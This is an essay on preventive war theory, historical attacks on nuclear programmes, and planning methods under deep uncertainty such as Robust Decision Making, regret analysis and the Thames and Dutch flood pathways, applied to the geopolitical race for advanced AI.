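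In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when a state with great military strength sees a deep decline coming that it cannot stop without war. If there are several great powers, that state must be clearly stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight more than one. If there are only two, it may attack even when they are about equal. His main cases are Germany in 1914 and 1939, though he goes back as far as Sparta and Carthage. In 1914, German generals expected that by about 1917 Russia's new railways and larger army would make it too strong to beat.

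Jack Levy, another political scientist, calls this reasoning "better now than later" and says that historians' accounts show it influenced many decisions for war. But generals who want a war for other reasons can also claim that delay is dangerous, and historians still argue about how much the fear of Russia mattered in 1914. Studying only wars also leaves out the declining powers that kept the peace. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it fell behind in the 1980s, but its leaders did not attack the West to stop the decline.

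A statistical test has to include such cases, and it needs some measure of what leaders expected. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a model to forecast states' future power, then estimated, for pairs of states, each one's chance of winning a later war. As a state's future chances rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory more directly than Allison's count does, because it compares pairs that fought with pairs that did not. Its weakness is that the expectations come from the researchers' model. Leaders' expectations about a neighbour's growing army may have been close to the model's forecasts, but there are no past cases from which to model what leaders expect from AI.

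*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) proves mathematically that a gradual shift in power can also cause a war if it goes on for long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay. AI progress would therefore not be safe merely because it was gradual.

### Hidden arms programmes

These studies mostly treat a power shift as something that happens to states. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts result from a decision to arm. A rival that sees the decision can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, which removes the reason to start building them. In their model, peace always holds if arming is fully visible. If a state might arm in secret, its rival may attack on suspicion alone. This supports Kreps's case for transparency more than Powell's model does, at least where states can choose whether to arm.

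Suspicion that an enemy is secretly building nuclear weapons can be enough to make preventive war worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear-armed enemy would do a state 100 units of harm, and a preventive war that removed the threat would do 5. War is then worthwhile once the state thinks the chance of a secret weapons programme is above 5%. If war would do 60 units of harm and the armed enemy only 50, war is never worthwhile, even if the state is certain the programme exists.

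Debs and Monteiro think this explains why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 but not North Korea, although only North Korea had an active nuclear weapons programme. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), they write that Washington expected an easy victory over Iraq, while North Korea could do terrible damage with conventional weapons. The United States already had few options against North Korea, so a North Korean bomb would change less. The September 11 attacks made American leaders less confident that they would spot a threat in time, and inspectors then could not prove that Iraq had no programme.

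*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, an earlier version of the theory, concludes that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. An effective threat of war deters most states from starting a weapons programme, so most of the states still under suspicion do not have one.

The political scientist David Lake accepts much of this but doubts that it captures what went wrong. He argues that the Bush administration was convinced Iraq was developing such weapons, and that it ignored the cost of governing the country afterwards. Saddam Hussein stayed ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran and potential rebels at home. Debs and Monteiro reply that American officials were not certain either way, and that war was possible without these mistakes. They concede that their theory cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb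 would matter so much. Lake notes that they based the theory on the Iraq case, so Iraq is not an independent test of it.

The model doesn't fit AI neatly. A state that gave up advanced AI would lose its benefits for medicine, science and economic growth as well as a weapon. A threat that would deter a state from pursuing nuclear weapons might therefore not deter it from pursuing AI, even if every state could see what the others were doing.

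### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Sarah Kreps, who argues for reaching AGI quickly, earlier studied preventive attacks with Matthew Fuhrmann. Their 2010 paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely between states with a history of violent conflict. Other researchers later reran the code on the same data and got the same estimate, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

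Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes many of these decisions and some later ones.

| Attacker and target | What happened | What seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Allies and Germany, 1942–44 | Repeated attacks on a heavy-water plant in Norway and its shipments | They were already at war |
| United States and China, early 1960s | Kennedy considered sabotage and even nuclear strikes, then held back | The military cost |
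| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor | Earlier wars, and a single main target |
| India and Pakistan, 1980s | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, but India called it off | Partly the fear of international condemnation |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Washington prepared to risk war, then made a deal | The military cost |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor before it began operating | Earlier wars, and a single main target |

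Several of these cases do not fit the statistics well. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not deter attackers, yet Fuhrmann thinks such concerns helped to restrain the United States and India. This may be because few targets in the data could retaliate severely, so their effect does not show up in the average. None of the targets in the 2010 study had nuclear weapons, so its finding about retaliation cannot be applied to the United States and China.

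It is also hard to tell when a government is serious about attacking. Fuhrmann writes that the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during their 1969 border crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes the historian Michael Gerson, who found no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike. In September 1969 a Soviet writer with links to the KGB hinted in a London newspaper at an attack, but he may have been trying to frighten Beijing into talks.

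Attacks on nuclear facilities outside an existing war were rare. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted two since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel and had spread its facilities around the country. Israel and the United States bombed those facilities in June 2025. Israel and Iran had fired directly on each other the year before, so by then the case was closer to the usual pattern of attacks during an existing conflict.

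Counting air raids also misses quieter attacks on individual scientists. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes a dataset in which at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. A state that would not dare to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres might still target its engineers.

### The monopoly that ended quietly

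From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually, and the two governments were becoming enemies. On a simple reading of the theory, the United States would have attacked before the Soviet Union had them, but it did not.

The first reason historians give is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. David Alan Rosenberg, who studied the declassified records, found that the United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, none of them assembled, and only about 30 aircraft able to carry them. In May 1949, a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning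 Western Europe.

American leaders also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Washington found out only after its nuclear monopoly had ended.

Politics and morality also weighed against preventive war. The United States had just demobilised most of its army, and many Americans associated surprise attacks with their enemies. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called in 1950 for a war to compel peace, the administration disowned his speech. NSC-68, that year's review of American strategy, rejected preventive war because it would probably fail and because many Americans would find it repugnant.

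The military reasons fit the theory, in which a state that doubts it would win has little reason to attack. But those reasons weakened as the American arsenal grew. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that officials took preventive war more seriously in these years than they later admitted. President Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war, but his government formally ruled out preventive war in 1954. That decision is harder to explain with the theory. Soviet bombs could by then have destroyed cities in allied countries, which made war more dangerous, but moral and political limits probably mattered too.

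### Rules made after the danger

The period was dangerous even without a preventive war. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States and its allies supplied the city by air to avoid fighting their way in. In Korea, American troops fought China's army, and Soviet pilots fought American ones. Both superpowers kept quiet about the Soviet pilots because publicity might have forced them to widen the war. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* calls the absence of direct great-power conflict the defining feature of international politics since 1945. Whether the Korean War fits that description depends on what counts as direct conflict and whether China was already a great power.

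The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came closest to war. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, hoping to have them ready before the United States found out. Debs and Monteiro describe this kind of hidden power shift. American spy planes spotted the missiles early, and Kennedy threatened force until Khrushchev agreed to remove them, partly in return for a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. American planners preparing an invasion did not know that Soviet forces on the island also had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

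During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments needed hours to exchange urgent messages. They agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They signed a treaty to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and one to limit missile defences in 1972. Most of the nuclear rules that people now regard as part of the international order came more than 17 years after Hiroshima, and after at least one crisis that could have ended in nuclear war. If rules for AI took as long, they could arrive after AI had finished changing the balance of power.

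Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But there has been only one nuclear rivalry of this size, and the fact that it did not lead to nuclear war does not tell us how much luck was involved.

Smaller clashes may become more common when a nuclear balance stabilises. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) found that, for pairs of nuclear-armed states, moving from an unstable to a stable balance was associated with a 950% rise in the probability of a militarised dispute, to about ten times the earlier level. States may feel freer to provoke each other when they expect neither side to use nuclear weapons. However, there are few such pairs, and a count of disputes treats a minor clash the same as one as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis.

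### Technology and ordinary growth

Atomic bombs are unusual because a few of them can change what a state can threaten. Most inventions change power by raising economic output, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large, rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studies three industrial revolutions and argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, determine which country grows fastest only as they spread through the whole economy. That takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States gained more by spreading new machine tools across its industries. Japan later excelled at making electronics, but the United States put computers to wider use. If Ding is right, the country with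 the best AI laboratory may not gain the most power.

Jeffrey Ding studies long-run growth, and his sample of three industrial revolutions is small. Germany's chemical industry still helped it fight the First World War by making explosives and poison gas. A country could likewise gain a military advantage from AI in a few areas, such as cyberattack, long before its economy pulled ahead.

Rivalry can also speed up the adoption of technology. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad found that, over the two centuries they studied, states adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few countries, because governments feared falling behind. They mainly tested how international politics affects technology, so their study does not show that inventions upset international orders. It does suggest that the slow adoption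 Narayanan and Kapoor describe might speed up as competition between Washington and Beijing grows. But the global distribution of power changes slowly, so even 200 years of history include few independent changes to learn from.

### How much carries over to AI

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this literature to AGI. They consider how large and fast a power shift leaders expect, whether an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. They work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

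They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which ended without an attack. A state might be more tempted to defend an AGI monopoly if AGI gave it a reliable way to disable a rival's programme, which the few American bombs of 1947 did not. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes also apply here. The paper's conclusions rest on scenarios and judgement, and readers could interpret "low" very differently.

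The paper's reasoning supports Mueller's advice not to oversell AGI. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that simply telling leaders about powerful AI could make an attack more likely. The paper's remedy, like one of Mueller's, is to build spare, dispersed and hardened data centres. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria worked partly because each country had one main target, which suggests that this remedy would help.

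On most of these measures, the United States and China look unlike the pairs of states in which one launched a preventive attack on the other. Both have nuclear weapons, both have AI facilities spread over large territories, and they last fought each other in Korea more than 70 years ago. As with Iraq, however, it is difficult to prove what a rival is not doing. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but it was already in conflict with the United States over other matters, so the attack shows only that data centres have become wartime targets.

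A better historical study would start from every large power shift that leaders expected, including those that ended peacefully, and use archives to establish what the leaders believed at the time. Researchers could then check Bell and Johnson's method against what leaders actually expected. For AI, the most useful evidence would show whether officials in Washington and Beijing think a lead would last, and whether either government has drawn up plans to attack the other's laboratories in peacetime. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades. Until the records are released, outsiders can watch whether the two countries begin dispersing their data centres and guarding their researchers, though both steps would also make sense as protection against ordinary spying.

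## Planning for many futures at once

Leaders have to set AI policy long before they can see the records that historians will later have. Planners usually settle on what will probably happen and then choose the policy that suits it best. Researchers who study deep uncertainty instead start with a plan that somebody already favours, look for futures in which it would fail, and try to fix the plan.

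This approach grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British fleet sailed to retake them. Everyone knew which forces would meet, and there was time to run the simulations before the fighting. Analysts who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the result. The colleagues declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight, and the sceptics questioned the value of that insight.

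Both groups were judging the models as forecasts. A model that could not predict the war might still have helped Britain decide which ships to send. Analysts could have run it under many different assumptions to find the conditions in which each mix of ships did badly.

### Starting from the plan

In traditional decision analysis, analysts agree on a model and on probabilities, then calculate which option does best on average. Lempert and colleagues warn that this can end in deadlock if decision-makers cannot agree on the assumptions. If they do agree, they may choose a plan that does very well in the expected future but fails in a surprising one. Forecasts are also easy for opponents to attack. A minister who justifies spare data centres by predicting AGI in 2030 invites an argument about the date, even though the data centres might be worth having anyway.

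Someone who starts from the plan claims that it does acceptably well in every future anyone can think of. A computer then searches for a future in which the plan fails. If a thorough search finds none, the case for the plan is stronger. Lempert and colleagues think this makes good use of both people and computers. People are good at inventing options and spotting patterns but tend to ignore inconvenient facts, while a computer can search thousands of cases without favouring anyone's plan.

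Large bureaucracies tend to filter out the doubts that planners need for such a search. Popper describes how junior analysts know which intelligence is shaky, while their superiors receive only a summary. The Pentagon's planning scenarios have a related problem. The armed services negotiate over them at length, and once they agree, nobody wants to reopen them because a new scenario might weaken the case for one service's programmes. Any uncertainty the negotiators left out therefore stays out of the planning.

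After the Cold War, the US Army adopted a simpler method called Assumption-Based Planning, which does not require a computer. Planners go through a written plan, mark the assumptions it depends on, and ask which of them could fail during the plan's lifetime. A navy that relies on missile submarines, for example, assumes that they will stay hard to detect. It could make the assumption safer by designing quieter submarines, and hedge against its failure by supporting a force of truck-mounted missiles. It also needs a signpost, which is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that the assumption may be failing, such as its own sonar crews finding its submarines more often in exercises.

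### Robust Decision Making step by step

Robust Decision Making adds the computer. The people who must decide, and others with a stake in the result, begin by drawing up four lists with the analysts:

1. uncertainties outside their control, such as how fast AI improves
2. options, such as export controls or spare data centres
3. relationships that connect the options and uncertainties to results, usually in the form of a computer model
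4. measures of success, which may differ from one party to another

David Robalino and Robert Lempert applied an early version of this method in 2000 to policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. In their model, producers chose among energy technologies and learned about new ones from their own experience and from others who had tried them. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. They judged each option mainly by the value of the world's economic output.

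The second step is to test every option against many futures. Robalino and Lempert assembled 1,611, aiming for as much variety as possible while requiring each to reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. Their forecasts of mid-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten, so a model's success in explaining the past was little guide to which forecast to trust. Two of the options, doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone, did consistently worse than the others and dropped out.

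Next, analysts look for the conditions under which each remaining option fails. The tax alone did slightly better than the combination if climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise, the combination did much better. Analysts can now use algorithms to search thousands of results for a short description that covers most of a plan's failures, such as "high climate damage and slow learning". Each description is a scenario, and it is less arbitrary than one a writer has imagined because it is based on how a particular plan fails.

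Finally, the planners revise the options and repeat the analysis. Robalino and Lempert had a computer search for overlooked futures that would overturn their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing their paper and found no plausible ones.

Lempert and colleagues relied more on revision when they studied sustainable development over a century. They began with fixed policies, ranging from Stay the Course to Crash Effort, and found that none was robust. They then tried policies that responded to events, searched for each one's worst case, and revised them. The final policy, Safety Valve, sets environmental milestones for the next ten years and adjusts policy each year to reach them, as long as the cost stays within limits. It did well on four measures of success. The researchers also tested it against surprises invented by experts and described the futures in which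 it would still fail, so that leaders who adopted it would know the risks they were taking.

The quality of the result depends on which futures analysts include. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful ones, because a few impossible futures do less harm than leaving out one that turns out to matter. The people who need a suitable model often can't afford to build one. Researchers have tested parts of the method in laboratories and with real planners, but there is little evidence on whether it leads to better decisions than ordinary planning, or how much better.

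### Measuring regret

Analysts often compare plans by their regret. A plan's regret in a given future is the best payoff any available plan achieves in that future minus its own payoff, so a plan that no other plan beats has zero regret. The table shows invented payoffs for three plans, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | Slow AI progress | Fast | Abrupt | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to slow progress | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | −10 (16) | 16 |
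| Tuned to abrupt progress | 2 (8) | 5 (1) | 6 (0) | 8 |
| Hedge | 8 (2) | 6 (0) | 2 (4) | 4 |

In the abrupt future, for example, the best available payoff is 6. The plan designed for slow progress gets −10, so its regret is 16. The statistician L. J. Savage suggested a rule that doesn't require probabilities, which is to choose the plan whose greatest regret is smallest. Here that plan is the hedge.

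Other rules for judging robustness give less clear answers. If planners want the best worst case, the hedge ties with the plan designed for abrupt progress, since neither ever scores below 2. If they count how often each plan comes first, all three tie, with one future each. If they set a regret limit of 4, only the hedge qualifies in every future, but with a limit of 2, each plan qualifies in two of the three. Planners therefore have to discuss which rule to use, preferably before they know which plan it favours.

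The choice of plan can depend on how likely each future is. Suppose the odds of slow, fast and abrupt progress are 80%, 15% and 5%. The plan tuned to slow progress scores 8.1 on average, and the hedge scores 7.4. Anyone confident in those odds who cares only about the average should choose the slow-progress plan despite the risk of the −10. If the chance of fast progress stays at 15%, the hedge has the highest average score when the chance of abrupt progress is between 10% and about 52%.

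People who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan. If the hedge is the better choice whenever the chance of abrupt progress is above 10%, an adviser who puts that chance at 15% and another who puts it at 50% should both choose it. They need to settle only whether the chance is above 10%, though critics reply that anyone who can answer that is already estimating probabilities.

Savage knew his rule had defects, and Lempert and colleagues list several. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. In the table, the plan tuned to slow progress has a greatest regret of 16 whether the chance of abrupt progress is one in two or one in a million. The rule also doesn't account for how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate it.

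Changing the list of options is one way to do so. Suppose an official adds a reckless fourth plan with payoffs of −10 under slow progress, −10 under fast progress and 14 under abrupt progress. Nobody would choose it, since its greatest regret is 20. But it raises the best payoff under abrupt progress to 14, so the hedge's greatest regret rises from 4 to 12. The plan tuned to abrupt progress still has a greatest regret of 8, so Savage's rule now selects it. An official who wanted a crash programme could therefore get it selected by proposing a worse plan. Lempert and colleagues guard against such results by using regret to find where plans fail and leaving the final choice to discussion.

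### Thresholds on the Thames

A plan can also change after it starts. An adaptive pathway is a sequence of measures, each of which takes over when the previous one is no longer enough. Planners decide in advance what they will monitor and what reading will trigger the next step. London's flood defences are one of the largest working examples.

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London, which operators close against storm tides to protect the lower walls upstream. The estuary's defences protect more than 1.4 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. The sea is rising, but nobody knows how fast it will rise later in the century. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan therefore ties each upgrade to a measured condition, as *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) explains. The deadlines in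 the table come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Threshold | Work to finish before the river reaches it | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme water level at Southend passes 5.24 metres | Raise downstream defences by 0.3 or 0.6 metres | 2040 |
| Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise upstream defences by 0.5 metres | 2050 |
| Extreme water level at the barrier passes 6.5 metres | Improve or replace the barrier; raise downstream defences by another 1–1.5 metres | 2070 |
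| Closures reach 50 a year again | Raise upstream defences by another 0.5 metres | 2090 |

An extreme water level here is one the river has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year, and heights are measured above the official British baseline. The limit of 50 closures leaves engineers enough time to maintain the gates. With higher walls upstream, operators can let higher tides through, so they close the barrier less often until the sea has risen further.

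When forecasts change, the dates move but the thresholds stay the same. Brand and Haigh helped build a tool that simulates future closures under different assumptions about sea level, tides, storms, river flow and the accuracy of flood forecasts. Its results led planners to bring forward the first deadline for raising London's defences from 2065 to 2050, which gave them fifteen fewer years to prepare but did not require a new plan.

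Keeping several options open costs money. The Environment Agency has seven options for the barrier in the later part of the century, including improving the present one or building another downstream. The costs and benefits of four of them are about equally balanced. The agency will choose by 2040, because a later decision might not leave enough time for design and construction before the 2070 deadline. Until then, it needs rights to the land for every option, in a part of England where land is in high demand. Whichever option it picks, the agency expects to need a barrier with a second set of gates and locks for ships by 2120.

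The plan does not protect everyone equally. In the marshes of the outer estuary, where there are few buildings, the agency will mostly keep defences at their present height and accept more flooding. A strategy that works acceptably well for the estuary as a whole can still do badly for some people there, which is a reason to ask whose measure of success the planners used.

Somebody also has to keep reviewing the plan. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes reviews every five years and a new version of the plan every ten. The 2021 review confirmed that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades and found that defences were wearing out faster.

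### The Dutch alarm system

Dutch planners adopted a similar method after new national climate scenarios appeared in 2006. All the plans based on the old scenarios needed revision, and the next set would presumably require revising them again. So the planners began to ask how much climate change each measure could withstand before it failed. They call that limit a tipping point, and use scenarios only to estimate when it will be reached.

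The Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water, now works this way. In *Uncertain rate of sea level rise calls for adaptive climate adaptation*, its commissioner, Peter Glas, told Dutch Water Sector that experts had identified tipping points for all the major sea barriers. So for a given expected rise in sea level, officials know when to start preparing the next measure. They review their strategies every six years. According to the programme's *The approach*, they sort decisions into those they must make now, those that can wait for the next review, and those that can wait longer.

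A separate Signal Group looks for reasons to change course sooner. The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* explains that its members come from bodies such as the national weather institute and the statistics office, use a method with eight indicators, and report every year. When the group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating, the responsible minister started a research programme in 2019. The first response to a signal can therefore be cheap, since officials were able to act on this warning without rebuilding the coast.

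A useful signal comes early enough to act on and is rarely a false alarm. Disasters such as great floods fail both tests because they are so rare that a planner who waits for one may act too late, or may mistake a single bad storm for a trend. Something that changes steadily and that people can measure often is a better guide, even if no law or target mentions it. A government worried about AI and cyberattacks would therefore learn more from the falling cost of breaking into a web browser, which Epoch's researchers estimate at about $1,000, than from waiting for the first national blackout.

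### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) apply some of these ideas to American strategy in their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government. They describe eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long period with uneven abilities? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced systems, or waiting to imitate them?

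| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main task for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first, guard the technology, and seek restraint with Beijing |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a commanding lead and reassure others |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare defences for when many actors have it |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build safeguards |
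| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Sustain a long contest in research and industry |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Spread the benefits safely |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Get American systems adopted abroad first |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G mobile networks |

The table shows assumptions that people often leave unstated. A government crash programme like the Manhattan Project might make sense in World 1, but Sullivan and Feldman doubt that World 2 would need one. Strict export controls on chips are valuable in Worlds 1 and 5. In World 3 their value depends on why copying is easy, and in World 7 they could backfire by slowing the spread of American systems. Two officials who agree on how chip controls work may therefore still argue about them, only because they assume different worlds.

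Some investments help in most of the scenarios: computing power, electricity, basic research, skilled people, manufacturing, allies and the management of AI's dangers. Their importance varies, and a government with a limited budget would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

Current evidence points tentatively to the worlds where copying is easy. The best downloadable models match the cybersecurity scores of the leading private ones within about seven months, and China does not appear in public to be racing to superintelligence. If both observations hold generally, the United States is in World 4 or World 8. Which one depends on whether progress levels off, the question on which experts disagree most. Still, a seven-month lag could be long enough to matter if progress became abrupt.

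Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. Unlike Robust Decision Making, their method starts from a forecast. In the regret example, officials whose base case was slow progress would begin with the plan that fails worst under abrupt progress, and their protection against abrupt progress would depend on how seriously they hedged. Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and they want intelligence agencies to track signals of movement between them, such as how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities. But they don't specify a reading that would trigger a change, as the Thames plan does by setting a threshold of 50 closures.

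How planners measure success matters more here than in flood planning. Sullivan and Feldman look for policies that secure America's advantage. World 2 does well on that measure because the United States would have no equal. For anyone trying to preserve the international order, World 2 comes close to domination by one state, and other governments would have to trust American promises of restraint. Sullivan and Feldman expect those governments to be uneasy, and they also write that in World 1 Washington might have to decide whether to stop others from reaching superintelligence. A Chinese planner could accept the same eight worlds and rank nearly every policy differently. Analysts who followed Lempert and colleagues would score each policy by several governments' measures and look for one that none of those governments found intolerable.

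### Stories, archetypes and no-regret steps

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has written five narrative scenarios for advanced AI. Lempert and colleagues think narratives are the best way to make people feel how different the future could be, but they also think any small set of stories is bound to be wrong. Five stories can show officials that their plans depend on one picture of the future, but not how many other futures would make those plans fail.

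Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, begin with strategies instead of futures. They credit the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan with a wide range of short- and medium-term steps, but find that the United States has given little attention to a complete national strategy. After surveying existing strategy documents, they offer six archetypal strategies to help people think about a national strategy. They finish with several no-regret steps that they say could lay foundations before Washington settles on a strategy.

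A no-regret step helps in every future considered and does serious harm in none. Despite the name, a step can pass this test and still be worse than another option in some futures. In the regret example, the hedge passes because all its payoffs are positive, but so does the plan tuned to abrupt progress, which scores 8 points below the best plan if progress is slow. The test rules out dangerous measures but doesn't rank the safe ones. Its result also depends on which futures the planners considered. Openly publishing AI models might look harmless in every world where AI levels off, but reckless in World 3.

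All three of these works are qualitative. Sullivan and Feldman give no payoffs or odds, the Centre for Future Generations uses stories, and Mazarr and Agachi compare strategies in words. By contrast, Robalino and Lempert calculated how each policy performed in 1,611 futures, and Brand and Haigh simulated how often a particular barrier would have to close. No published study seems to have applied the full Robust Decision Making method to AI strategy.

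Describing the possible worlds may be enough to expose a bad assumption, but it becomes unmanageable as questions are added, because each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds. Sullivan and Feldman would drop questions as events answer them. If superintelligence proved to be within reach, they would stop asking whether progress levels off and might ask instead whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous. That swap would keep the number of worlds at eight, but ten open questions would give 1,024, too many for a committee to discuss one by one.

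### What a computed plan would need

Free software for such a study already exists. The harder part would be specifying how policies lead to results. Flood planners can rely on physics, but scholars of the AI race disagree about whether it resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Lempert and colleagues would test each policy under both games rather than insist on settling the dispute first. If the same policy did best in both, the dispute would matter less to a minister than it seems to.

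Planning for AI also differs from planning for floods because rivals respond to plans. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China would start racing almost at once, turning World 2 into something like World 1. A simple regret table leaves this out because it assumes the plan does not affect which future occurs. It could therefore overrate a plan designed for abrupt progress if adopting that plan would frighten a rival into racing. The computer model would have to include the rival's response, which nobody knows well.

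The greatest difference from the Thames is that governments may have much less time to prepare for AI. The Environment Agency allows thirty years between choosing a barrier and having it in operation. Suppose a government needs two years to build spare data centres and wants them ready before the highest score on Epoch's capabilities index reaches a dangerous level. At the trend of 14 points a year, it should start when the highest score is 28 points below that level. If progress doubles in speed just after work starts, the score will reach that level in one year, with the work half done. Starting at 56 points below would leave enough time even then, but the government would spend the money two years earlier than the old trend required.

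An adaptive plan is therefore only as good as its warning. Suppose we replace the reckless option in the regret example with an adaptive one, in which the government prepares lightly, watches its signposts, and changes course if they move. This option pays 9 under slow progress and 6 under fast progress. Under abrupt progress it pays 5 if the warning comes in time and −3 if it does not. With a timely warning, its regret is never more than 1, which easily beats the hedge. If the warning is late, its regret under abrupt progress is 9, more than twice the hedge's 4. On average, the adaptive option has less regret than the hedge under abrupt progress only if the chance of a timely warning is above 62.5%.

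Few governments could count on such odds today. The most informative readings would come from unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful about its own unreleased models. Governments could improve the odds by arranging access to such evidence from domestic companies, but they would still see little of a rival's laboratories. It therefore makes little sense to wait for a signpost before starting measures that take years to complete and help in most futures, such as building spare data centres. Triggers suit steps that a government has already paid to prepare and can take within weeks.

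## The case for estimating probabilities

A government that waits for a signpost is betting that the warning will come in time, whether or not anyone works out the odds. People who favour estimating probabilities think every policy contains a bet like this. Spare data centres are worth building only if an attack or breakdown is likely enough to justify the cost, and a minister who doesn't build them has in effect judged that it isn't. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that every decision involves a forecast.

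Planners who test plans against a list of futures still make assumptions about how likely those futures are. If they leave a future off the list, they treat it as if it had no chance of happening. If they include two versions of slow progress and one of abrupt progress, then count the futures in which each plan does well, they give slow progress two-thirds of the weight without choosing that figure or having to defend it.

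### A fair chance

In early 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, about a CIA plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They answered that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote that phrase later said he had meant it as a warning, and that the chiefs put the odds at about three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps took it to mean that the plan should work. Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the invasion, and after it failed he wondered why nobody had warned him. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2019) uses the story in *War and Chance* to show how vague words let people disagree without noticing.

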